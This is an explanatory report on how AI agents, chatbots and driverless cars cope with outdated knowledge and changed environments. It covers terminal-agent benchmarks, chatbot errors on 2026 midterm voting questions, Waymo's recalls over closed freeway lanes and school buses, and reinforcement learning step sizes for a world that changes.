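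### Old code and changed tools

Code is a stricter test than news because a program either runs or doesn't. GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark from 2025, contains 328 Python problems, each requiring a specific version of a library. Hidden tests run the code with that version installed. The leading commercial models of the time solved only 48% to 51% of the problems.

Not all of these failures come from outdated knowledge. A model may well have been trained on material about every version in the test and still mix them up, because its training data contains years of code for the old interface and less for the new one. A later cutoff wouldn't necessarily help. Giving the model the documentation for the installed version would probably help more.

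The problem grows when a model works as an *agent*, issuing commands on a computer and reading the results until the task is done. An agent's plan relies on many unwritten assumptions, for example that a certain folder is writable or that a tool accepts a certain option. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how agents cope when one of these assumptions stops being true.

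Singh and colleagues began with existing tasks for agents that work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. GPT-5.5 solved each task several times, and a program based on the same model examined the successful attempts to identify the assumptions behind them. The program then changed the environment so that one assumption failed, but kept the instructions and grading the same. In one example, the agent normally saves its result in a folder called `/workspace`, and the change makes that folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if the original solution now failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 could still solve it at least once without being told about the change. This left 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections.

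The pairs therefore allow a nearly direct test for staleness. Seven models made five attempts at each task. The table gives their success rates on the easiest and hardest of the three collections.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
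| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks. On average, the models solved 84.1% of the original Endless Terminals tasks but only 53.4% of the changed ones. The corresponding averages were 56.2% and 39.8% for Terminal-Bench 2, and 63.6% and 37.6% for TB-Lite, the third collection. A model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict its score on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points lower on the changed ones.

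An agent might fail because it doesn't know that something has changed, or because it can't find another way to do the job. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues reran the Endless Terminals tasks with a sentence in the instructions that described the change but not how to deal with it. The added sentence recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, with individual models ranging from 59% to 82%. Most of the agents could therefore do the changed tasks once they knew what was different. A company that updates its software can get much of this benefit simply by giving its agents the release notes.

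Without the notes, the agents usually came across evidence of the change, but some of them made little use of it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of their attempts. GPT-5.5 worked out the cause in 79% of attempts and revised its approach in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. Weaker agents more often repeated a command that had already failed, and then gave up early. Allowing more reasoning between commands helped two of the three models that Singh and colleagues tested this way. GPT-5.4-mini solved 62% of the changed tasks at its highest reasoning setting and 42% at its lowest.

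Ordinary practice on terminal tasks didn't teach this kind of recovery well. When Singh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on unchanged tasks, its success rate rose from 36% to 57% on the originals but only from 7% to 11% on the changed versions. When half the training tasks were changed versions, it succeeded on 28% to 30% of new changed tasks and did no worse on the originals.

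These success rates don't predict how often a real software update will make an agent fail, because Singh and colleagues selected changes that broke a working solution, and most updates break nothing that a given task needs. The selection also relied on GPT-5.5 throughout, which may favour that model in the comparison. Read-only folders have existed for a long time, so some of the failures reflect an agent's lack of preparation for an unusual computer more than outdated knowledge. The results are better evidence about what happens after an assumption fails, for whatever reason.

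### How much search can fix

Most chatbots can now search the web, so they can answer questions about events after their training cutoff without being retrained. This works only if the model searches when it needs to, the search finds a page that is correct and current, and the model uses that page even where it contradicts the training data.

The first step can fail without the user noticing. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how often its Claude models searched when given more than 600 prompts about the American midterm elections of November 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 searched in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. The models answered the rest without searching, although the election was still months away and candidates were still filing. Anthropic regards these rates as evidence that users consistently get up-to-date information. But all three published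 example prompts mention 2026, which makes it obvious that the answer depends on the date. Models may well search less often for questions like the one about lead in the blood, where nothing in the wording suggests that the answer could have changed.

If the model does search, it may find a page that conflicts with what it learned in training. In the 2024 study *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou gave models questions along with documents in which they had altered the answer, for example by changing a drug dose. When a model had answered correctly without the document, it still adopted the document's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. This was less likely if the altered value was far from the true one, or if the model had assigned a high probability to its original answer.

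A model that resists implausible documents has some protection against errors on the web, but it could also reject correct information when the world has changed. If a fee has tripled since the cutoff, the correct new figure looks as implausible as a typo would. A model may be least likely to accept a correction where its knowledge is most out of date. *ClashEval* didn't test this directly, since its altered documents were false. In principle, a model could compare a page's date with its own cutoff and prefer the page when it is newer, but many pages carry no date, and models often get their own cutoff wrong.

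Better documents don't remove the whole effect of age either. In the tests with Daily Oracle, searching a collection of news articles improved the forecasts, but accuracy still declined clearly over time. The researchers also gave the models the article from which each question came. They conclude that missing facts are a separate problem from outdated *representations*, the internal patterns through which a model interprets names and words. A model whose training text never mentioned a new party or product may understand a correct article about it less well than a model whose training text did.

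### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The midterms were a large test of chatbots in everyday use. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people who asked wanted information, such as how to register. Questions about voting are a good test of staleness because deadlines and candidates change with each election and official sources publish the right answers.

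*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which tested seven chatbots and search assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, asked them about 63 close races, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

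The answers cited about ten web pages each on average, so the chatbots were clearly searching in much of the test, and old training data alone can't explain the errors. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain them either. The likelier causes are differences in how the chatbots search, which pages they choose and how accurately they read them. The published figures combine outdated answers with answers that were never true, so they give an upper limit on the number of errors due to staleness.

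McQue (2026) reported the study for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to a separate experiment, in which NPR had pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, and argued that few voters use ChatGPT that way.

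Anthropic's objection affects how to interpret Claude's error rate, but it may make little practical difference. One of Anthropic's safeguards is a banner on Claude.ai that directs people to TurboVote, a voter information service. The banner offers a better source but doesn't correct the answer. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who trusted that answer and ignored the banner could have lost the chance to register.

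Other tests that year produced different error rates, partly because they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The research company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). An answer that leaves out a step counts as a failure in the first study, but not necessarily in the second.

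Forum AI also found that the chatbots made errors on 44% of questions about breaking news and 26% of "evergreen" questions, whose answers don't depend on recent events, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The 18-point gap gives a rough idea of how much harder recent events are, but it isn't a measure of staleness, since early news reports also contradict one another. The 26% error rate on evergreen questions shows that many errors have nothing to do with age.

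A chatbot that searches the web is only as current as the pages it finds, and even a newly published page can contain old or invented information. For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every American county. Many of the errors in the roughly 3,000 guides came from websites the chatbots cited, and these sites appeared to have used AI to write their own text. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place.

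A chatbot can avoid this by taking the facts from a supplier that keeps them up to date. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. This can work for a narrow subject with an official answer, if the chatbot uses the supplier's data whenever the subject comes up. Schaul and Duncan found significant errors despite such partnerships.

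### Locating the fault

A wrong answer from a chatbot with search can come from its training, from the search or from how it read the results. An operator can usually tell which by asking the same question three times: with search off, with search on, and with a correct, current document pasted into the prompt.

| Search off | Search on | Document supplied | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The training data is out of date, but search makes up for it |
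| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model didn't search, or it found poor pages |
| Right | Wrong | Right | A false or old page displaced a correct answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misreads the document or sticks to its old answer |

Because a model's answers vary, the operator needs to test each condition several times. For a failure in the second row, the operator can use the search log to tell whether the chatbot didn't search or found a bad page. Only the last row gives much reason to retrain the model. For the second and third, the operator would do better to change when the chatbot searches and which sites it may use. The first row needs no immediate repair, but the answer will be wrong whenever the search fails.

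## Finding what is stale when roads close

A chatbot can spend several seconds looking for a current web page before it answers. A driverless car at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres every second, so it must have information about a closed lane in advance or detect the closure as it approaches. It can draw on a stored map, outside reports of closures, its own sensors and staff in a control room. Any of these can be out of date or wrong, and even correct information won't help if the car's planner puts avoiding some other danger ahead of staying out of roadworks.

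The best-documented case is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Between April and November 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes or freeway construction zones at least 24 times. American manufacturers have to report safety defects to the government, so Waymo's account of the causes is public.

### How a car finds out that a road has closed

Most robotaxis carry a high-definition map, which records lane edges, signs, crossings and permitted turns far more precisely than a phone's navigation map. The car uses the map to work out where it is and plan its route, much as a warehouse robot does. The map goes out of date when a crew repaints the lanes or puts out cones.

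Road agencies plan most freeway works in advance. Many American agencies publish the schedules as feeds in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the US Department of Transportation helped to develop. An entry gives the road, the affected lanes and the start and end times, and it can mark each time as confirmed or estimated. The feeds are wrong when a crew starts an hour early or closes a different ramp, and they may never include an emergency closure after a crash.

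Cameras can pick out signs and the orange of the cones. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, locates the cones even in the dark. Working out what the cones mean is harder. The federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* recommends that the gap in feet between cones along a closed lane be no more than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 miles an hour, that allows gaps of 130 feet (40 metres), which a car less than 5 metres long can easily fit through. A program that only looked for obstacles would find a wide gap and an empty lane behind it. The cones close the lane only by convention, so the car has to treat a row of separate objects as a continuous boundary.

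Remote staff can answer a car's queries and suggest a path, though at Waymo the car still does the driving. This works well when a car stops at a confusing set of cones and sends a query. If its software has classified the closed lane as open, nothing triggers a query, and staff may not find out until the car is among the construction vehicles.

A planner then has to weigh the closure against everything else on the road. Suppose a car can either stay behind a hazard in its own lane or move into a lane that may be closed. Let $p$ be the car's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, $c_{\text{zone}}$ the planner's penalty for driving in a closed lane, and $c_{\text{hazard}}$ its penalty for staying put. A planner that minimises the expected penalty changes lanes when

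$$p\,c_{\text{zone}} < c_{\text{hazard}}$$

With penalties of 10 and 4, the car moves over whenever it estimates the probability that the lane is closed at below 40%. It can enter a closed lane because its sensors produced an estimate of 20% where any human driver would have been sure. It can also enter because the developers set $c_{\text{zone}}$ to 3 instead of 10, which makes it move over even when it is certain that the lane is closed. Real planners weigh many more factors, but in any design the two errors look the same to someone watching from the roadside.

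### Research on outdated maps and work zones

Researchers who want to train a program to notice an outdated map have few examples, because most stretches of road don't change in a given month. For *Trust, but Verify* (2021), Lambert and Hays searched nine months of records from a fleet of test cars in six North American cities and collected about 1,000 drives, of which about 200 contained a real map change. They created training examples by altering the maps. For example, they might delete a crossing from the map and pair the result with camera images in which the crossing was still there. Programs trained on these invented changes could also detect real ones.

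Lambert and Hays focused on lane markings and crossings, which tend to stay changed for years, so their work is of limited help with cones that a crew puts out for one night. Later researchers have tried to make the map changes used in training more realistic. In *ArgoTweak* (2025), Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt edited individual elements of real maps to create plausible older versions, and found that models trained on these carried over better to real data than models trained on cruder invented changes.

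Because changes are rare, a large share of alarms can also be false. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 stretches of road differs from the map, and that a detector catches 90% of the changed stretches but also raises an alarm on 1% of the unchanged ones. Only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If a second car also raises an alarm, the probability of a real change rises to about 89%, provided the two cars' errors are unrelated. Cars with the same software may well misread the same shadow, so the real gain is probably smaller. Pannen and colleagues, in *How to Keep HD Maps for Automated Driving Up To Date* (2020), proposed collecting such evidence from ordinary connected cars, because special mapping vehicles pass each road too rarely.

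Pooling reports is a good way to correct a map, but the first car to reach a new closure has to recognise the work zone by itself. *ROADWork* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of images and videos of work zones in 18 American cities. General-purpose detectors, which search an image for whatever objects a user names, did badly on it. Training a detector on the collection raised its average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections, by 32.2 points. Programs also got better at reading the signs when they first cropped and enlarged each one.

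Ghosh and colleagues then predicted the path a car should take through each work zone. About 75% of the paths were within half a degree of the correct direction, 8 percentage points more than when the program ignored the work-zone objects. Half a degree is 0.9 metres at 100 metres, or about a quarter of a lane. The other quarter of the paths had larger errors, and on a freeway some of those could put a car on the wrong side of the cones.

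Models that can describe pictures in general can still have trouble with work zones. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on planning a path through work zones. Mainstream models of the time failed in 68% of cases. Giving a model access to worked examples of earlier failures cut the average position error to roughly a third. The tested models were research models that relied mostly on cameras. Waymo's cars have lidar and far more training data, so the percentages don't carry over to them, but the results suggest that work zones remain difficult even for programs that handle ordinary streets well.

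### Waymo's freeway entries in 2026

Waymo describes the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it wrote and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published. On April 11, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. Road crews had planned these zones, so in principle the closures could have been on the cars' maps. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started to review the events on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced what it calls operational mitigations, which were meant to help the cars recognise and respond to closures.

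Despite these measures, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction on May 18. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed the entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These are the two errors in the inequality above. Better advance notice of planned closures would have kept some cars away from the area, but it would not have corrected either error in a car that still got there.

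On June 8 Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns them all and could update their software itself, so no car had to go to a dealer. NHTSA published a first version of the report, dated June 17, in which Waymo described the remedy as still to come. The amended version of July 2 states that Waymo had begun installing the new software on June 16, started to resume freeway driving on June 25, and updated every vehicle by June 29. The return to freeways was probably gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as a new development on July 29.

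The June remedy was much broader than April's. Waymo improved how its cars recognised freeway construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. The cars would also slow down when they detected that they might be inside a zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one.

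Cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Waymo reported eight such events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). According to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and the three cars that entered on November 9 passed cones marking the lanes as closed for construction. Waymo had by then taken at least three rounds of measures, in April, June and November, and cars entered closed lanes again after each one.

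The accounts of early November don't fully match. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. This could be part of the group of eight, or the November 9 event under a different date. The date matters because an entry on November 5 couldn't show whether the November 6 update worked.

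On November 6 a Waymo car also tried to overtake California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Five days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from driving on freeways without a human driver. It cited an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The company then stopped freeway trips across the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply. Five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway service before the halt, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving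 cars* (2026).

Waymo filed a new recall, number 26E086, on November 19. It covers 4,488 vehicles, including those with the newer sixth-generation driving system, and Waymo describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. As of November 30, the company was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways, except for tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Surface-street service continued. Potter writes that before the state lifts its restriction, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The state has given no date for lifting the restriction.

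### Flooded roads and school buses

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this defect. The sensors worked, but the planner chose the wrong response, so training the car on more pictures of floods would not have fixed the problem.

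Waymo responded the same day by tightening its limits on where, when and in what conditions the cars may drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on May 6.

The school-bus recall began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. American drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars with the new release sometimes stopped for a school bus, but the software then classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while children could still be crossing.

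The roads and the buses had not changed, and the old software would presumably have kept stopping correctly, so the fault was in a new policy rather than a stale one. It also shows that an update can break something that used to work.

Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district reported 19 violations that school year. Five of them happened after Waymo had written on November 5 that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated, since the installation took until November 17.

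Later evidence is more serious for Waymo. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles after finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

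A majority of incidents after the correction proves that the problem continued, but the correction may still have reduced their frequency. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and schools were then in session for about 38 weeks before the inquiry opened in November 2026. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by 70%, more of them would have happened after the correction than before it. Any violation could still endanger a child in the road, but a 70% fall would call for different repairs than no fall.

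Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, that in all three recalls Waymo relied on a quick fix to keep its cars running and then had further incidents. Restrictions on particular places and conditions require a company to track every road hazard in real time, and he doubts that any company can. The autumn entries strengthen his case, because by then Waymo had changed the driving software as well as the restrictions. He also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network handles most of the processing between sensors and steering, has made faults harder to repair, but Waymo's filings contain nothing that would settle this.

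### Stale or unprepared

Waymo's filings attribute the entries into freeway construction zones to problems with recognition and priorities. They don't mention distribution shift, and nothing in them suggests that freeway construction had changed since the company trained its software. Crews were using cones and closure signs long before Waymo existed. But Waymo only started offering highway rides in late 2025, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, so by April it had just a few months of experience with passengers on freeways.

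Whether the system is stale depends on which part of it we examine. A route that sends a car up a ramp in Phoenix was correct the day before the ramp closed and wrong the day after, so the route had gone stale, as had any map that still marked the ramp as open. The learned policy was unprepared for the cones and closure signs rather than stale, because the same software would probably have driven between the same cones a year earlier.

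An operator with access to a car's log can usually tell these faults apart.

| What the log contains | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An agency had listed the closure, but the car's map had the lane open | Closure data arrived late or never reached the map | Faster map updates |
| The car's software didn't classify the cones or signs as a closure | Perception | Training on more work zones |
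| The software classified the closure correctly and the car entered anyway | Priorities in the planner | A larger penalty for closed lanes |
| The car asked for help and staff directed it into the closure | Remote procedures | Better information for staff |

Only the first row describes something that was right and went out of date. One entry can belong to several rows. In Phoenix, the cars drove past closure signs, so perception failed whether or not the maps were current. The flooded road belongs in the third row, with water in place of cones. Waymo's "and/or" doesn't specify how many of the Bay Area entries in May belong in the second row and how many in the third.

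The case therefore suggests that a driverless car depends heavily on information that goes out of date, such as its map. It is only weak evidence that learned driving policies decay with age. When a closure is missing from the map, the car's own recognition of cones and signs is the only protection left, and a weakness in that recognition can go unnoticed for months while the map is correct.

The entries also came in groups, with five cars on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. All the cars in a fleet share one map and nearly the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too, whereas human drivers who misread a row of cones mostly do so independently. Sharing could also help the fleet if, as in a warehouse, the first car's report kept the others away. Waymo's filings don't give the times of the entries, so it isn't clear whether a report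 could have come soon enough.

### The missing number of closures

Waymo defends itself by citing its overall safety record, reporting 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. It also says that no collisions or injuries occurred in the events behind the November freeway recall (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo called these events "largely isolated incidents" and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. Earlier, in response to the June recall, it had acknowledged "an area of improvement" around construction zones (*Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*).

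The crash figures are important for judging whether robotaxis make roads safer in general, but they are weak evidence about how the cars handle closed lanes. They average over all of Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel, and Waymo had only recently added freeways in five areas. A car could be very dangerous in work zones and hardly affect the average, because it spends so little time there.

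Eleven entries without a collision are only limited evidence of safety. If each entry had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all eleven without one, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size. This calculation also assumes that the entries were independent, which isn't true of cars entering the same closure. California's regulator was mainly concerned about the construction workers, who are on foot and have little protection if a car comes through the cones at speed.

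The counts can't show whether the June software helped, either. Waymo's cars entered closures 13 times in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 times in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. What matters is the rate

$$r = \frac{\text{entries into closed lanes}}{\text{closed lanes that the cars encountered}}$$

and Waymo has published only the top half of the fraction. If its cars came across equally many closures in both periods, the rate fell by about 15%, which could easily be chance. If they came across three times as many in the autumn, it fell by about 72%. The rate could also have risen, if there was less roadwork or if the cars drove fewer freeway miles. The restrictions after April 20 complicate the comparison further, since they reduced freeway driving during part of the first period.

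Total freeway miles would be a poor substitute for the number of closures, because driving a thousand miles on an open freeway doesn't test how a car handles a closure. One night of resurfacing on Route 101 may test the whole fleet. Waymo could probably estimate the number of closures by checking its own logs against the agencies' closure records. It would need those records because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one doesn't log a closure.

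## Why standard reinforcement learning does not say when or how fast to adapt

Even an operator with a complete record of closures needs a rule for how many bad trips justify giving up a route and how soon to try it again. Standard reinforcement learning theory does not supply one, because it describes an agent learning in a world that does not change. Theories of changing worlds do include such rules, but most require a number that describes how much the world will change.

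### An equation for one fixed world

The best policy in an MDP comes from the Bellman optimality equation. If $v_*(s)$ is the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$, then

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_*(s') \right]$$

A state's value is the immediate reward of its best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The solution to this equation is a fixed point, a set of values that the equation leaves unchanged. The best policy then takes the action that maximises this sum in each state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this discounted setting there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and never changes over time.

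If $P$ or $R$ changes, the equation has a new solution, but it contains nothing about how an agent would notice the change or get from the old solution to the new one.

An agent that doesn't know $P$ and $R$ has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it makes the update

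$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The expression in brackets is the error of the old estimate, and the step size $\alpha$ is the fraction of that error that the agent corrects. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the successive step sizes satisfy

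$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition keeps the steps large enough in total to correct any initial error. The second makes them shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit satisfies both. A constant step size of 0.1 violates the second, so the estimates never settle. This is a defect when the environment is fixed, but it keeps the agent responsive when the environment changes.

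### A closed aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the loading dock through aisle A or aisle B. A has taken 40 seconds on average over 10,000 trips, and B takes 60 seconds, so the robot uses A. Then somebody blocks A. If the robot enters it now, it has to turn round and take a detour, and the trip takes 90 seconds. The robot should now switch to B.

With a step size of $1/n$, the robot's estimate for A is the plain average of all its trips there. After $k$ trips into the blocked aisle, the estimate is

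$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40 + 90k}{10{,}000 + k}$$

which passes 60 only at $k = 6{,}667$. The first blocked trip is 50 seconds longer than expected, but it raises the estimate by just 0.005 seconds. By the time the robot prefers B, it has wasted about 56 hours. The delay is always two thirds of the number of earlier trips, so a robot with ten times as much experience takes ten times as long to adapt.

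With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate after $k$ blocked trips is $90 - 50 \times 0.9^k$. It rises to 45, 49.5, 53.6, 57.2 and then 60.5 seconds, so the robot switches after five trips and has wasted two and a half minutes.

A larger step size also makes the robot overreact to one-off delays. The last column of this table shows how long a single slow trip would have to take to make the robot stop using A, even though nothing there had lastingly changed.

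| Step size | Blocked trips before the robot prefers B | One slow trip that makes it switch |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$, after 10,000 trips | 6,667 | About 56 hours |
| 0.01 | 51 | 34 minutes |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 seconds |

At 0.1, one breakdown in the aisle could be enough. The right compromise depends on how much trip times vary and how often aisles close, but the standard model does not include the frequency of closures.

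In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) compared Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 to Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero. The environment switched at random among ten MDPs, on average once every 1,000 steps, and the agent observed its state but not which MDP was active. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with the constant step size collected more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. The result is good evidence against letting the step size shrink to zero, but they didn't compare 0.1 with other constants, so it doesn't help anyone choose one.

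### The aisle reopens

Suppose the robot has switched to B, with an estimate of 60.5 seconds for A, and the aisle reopens the next morning. A *greedy* robot, which always takes the option with the best estimate, will never try A again. Its estimate for A therefore stays at 60.5 whatever the step size, and every later trip takes 20 seconds longer than necessary. The proof for Q-learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent keeps trying every option.

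The usual remedy is to act at random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of occasions. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the value in Abel and colleagues' experiment, a robot with two options would try A on 7.5% of its trips. It would try the reopened aisle after about 13 trips on average, and one good trip would lower its estimate for A to 58.4 seconds, enough for it to choose A again. If the aisle had been closed for months, occasional failed attempts would have pushed the estimate close to 90 seconds. The robot would then need nine good trips through A, which would take about 120 trips in total. The failed attempts also add an average of 2.25 seconds per trip while the aisle is closed.

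Another remedy is to let the values of untried options fade. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, adapt an idea from models of how rodents learn in changing conditions. Their method picks states at random and moves the value of every action there towards a baseline $b$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\, b$$

where $\eta$ is the forgetting rate. If the baseline is optimistic, a neglected option gradually looks better until the agent tries it again. Across six changing environments, the method improved the standard learner that Störck and colleagues combined it with every time.

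They also derived the best forgetting rate for an option that the agent last tried $\tau$ steps ago. If the option's true value changes by at most $\Delta$ per step, the old estimate may be wrong by as much as its original error plus $\Delta\tau$. The baseline's error is its distance from the true value. Under their bound, it is best to forget the old estimate completely ($\eta = 1$) if its possible error is larger than the baseline's, and to forget nothing ($\eta = 0$) if it is smaller. In practice, nobody usually knows which error is larger, so they choose a rate in between.

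### The price of change

Researchers have worked out the cost of change most fully for the *multi-armed bandit*, a model named after slot machines. At each of $T$ steps, the agent picks one of $K$ options and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. The two aisles form a bandit with $K = 2$. *Regret* is the reward that the agent loses compared with always picking the option that is best at that moment:

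$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu_t^* - \mu_t \right)$$

where $\mu_t^*$ is the average reward of the best option at step $t$ and $\mu_t$ that of the option the agent picks.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit how much the world can change by giving it a *variation budget* $V$. They take the largest change in any option's average reward between one step and the next, and require that these changes add up to no more than $V$:

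$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left| \mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k \right| \le V$$

If a trip of $x$ seconds earns a reward of $1 - x/100$, blocking aisle A lowers its average reward from 0.6 to 0.1. This change uses 0.5 units of the budget, so a budget of 10 allows 20 closures or reopenings of this size. A gradual slowdown could use up the same budget in thousands of tiny steps.

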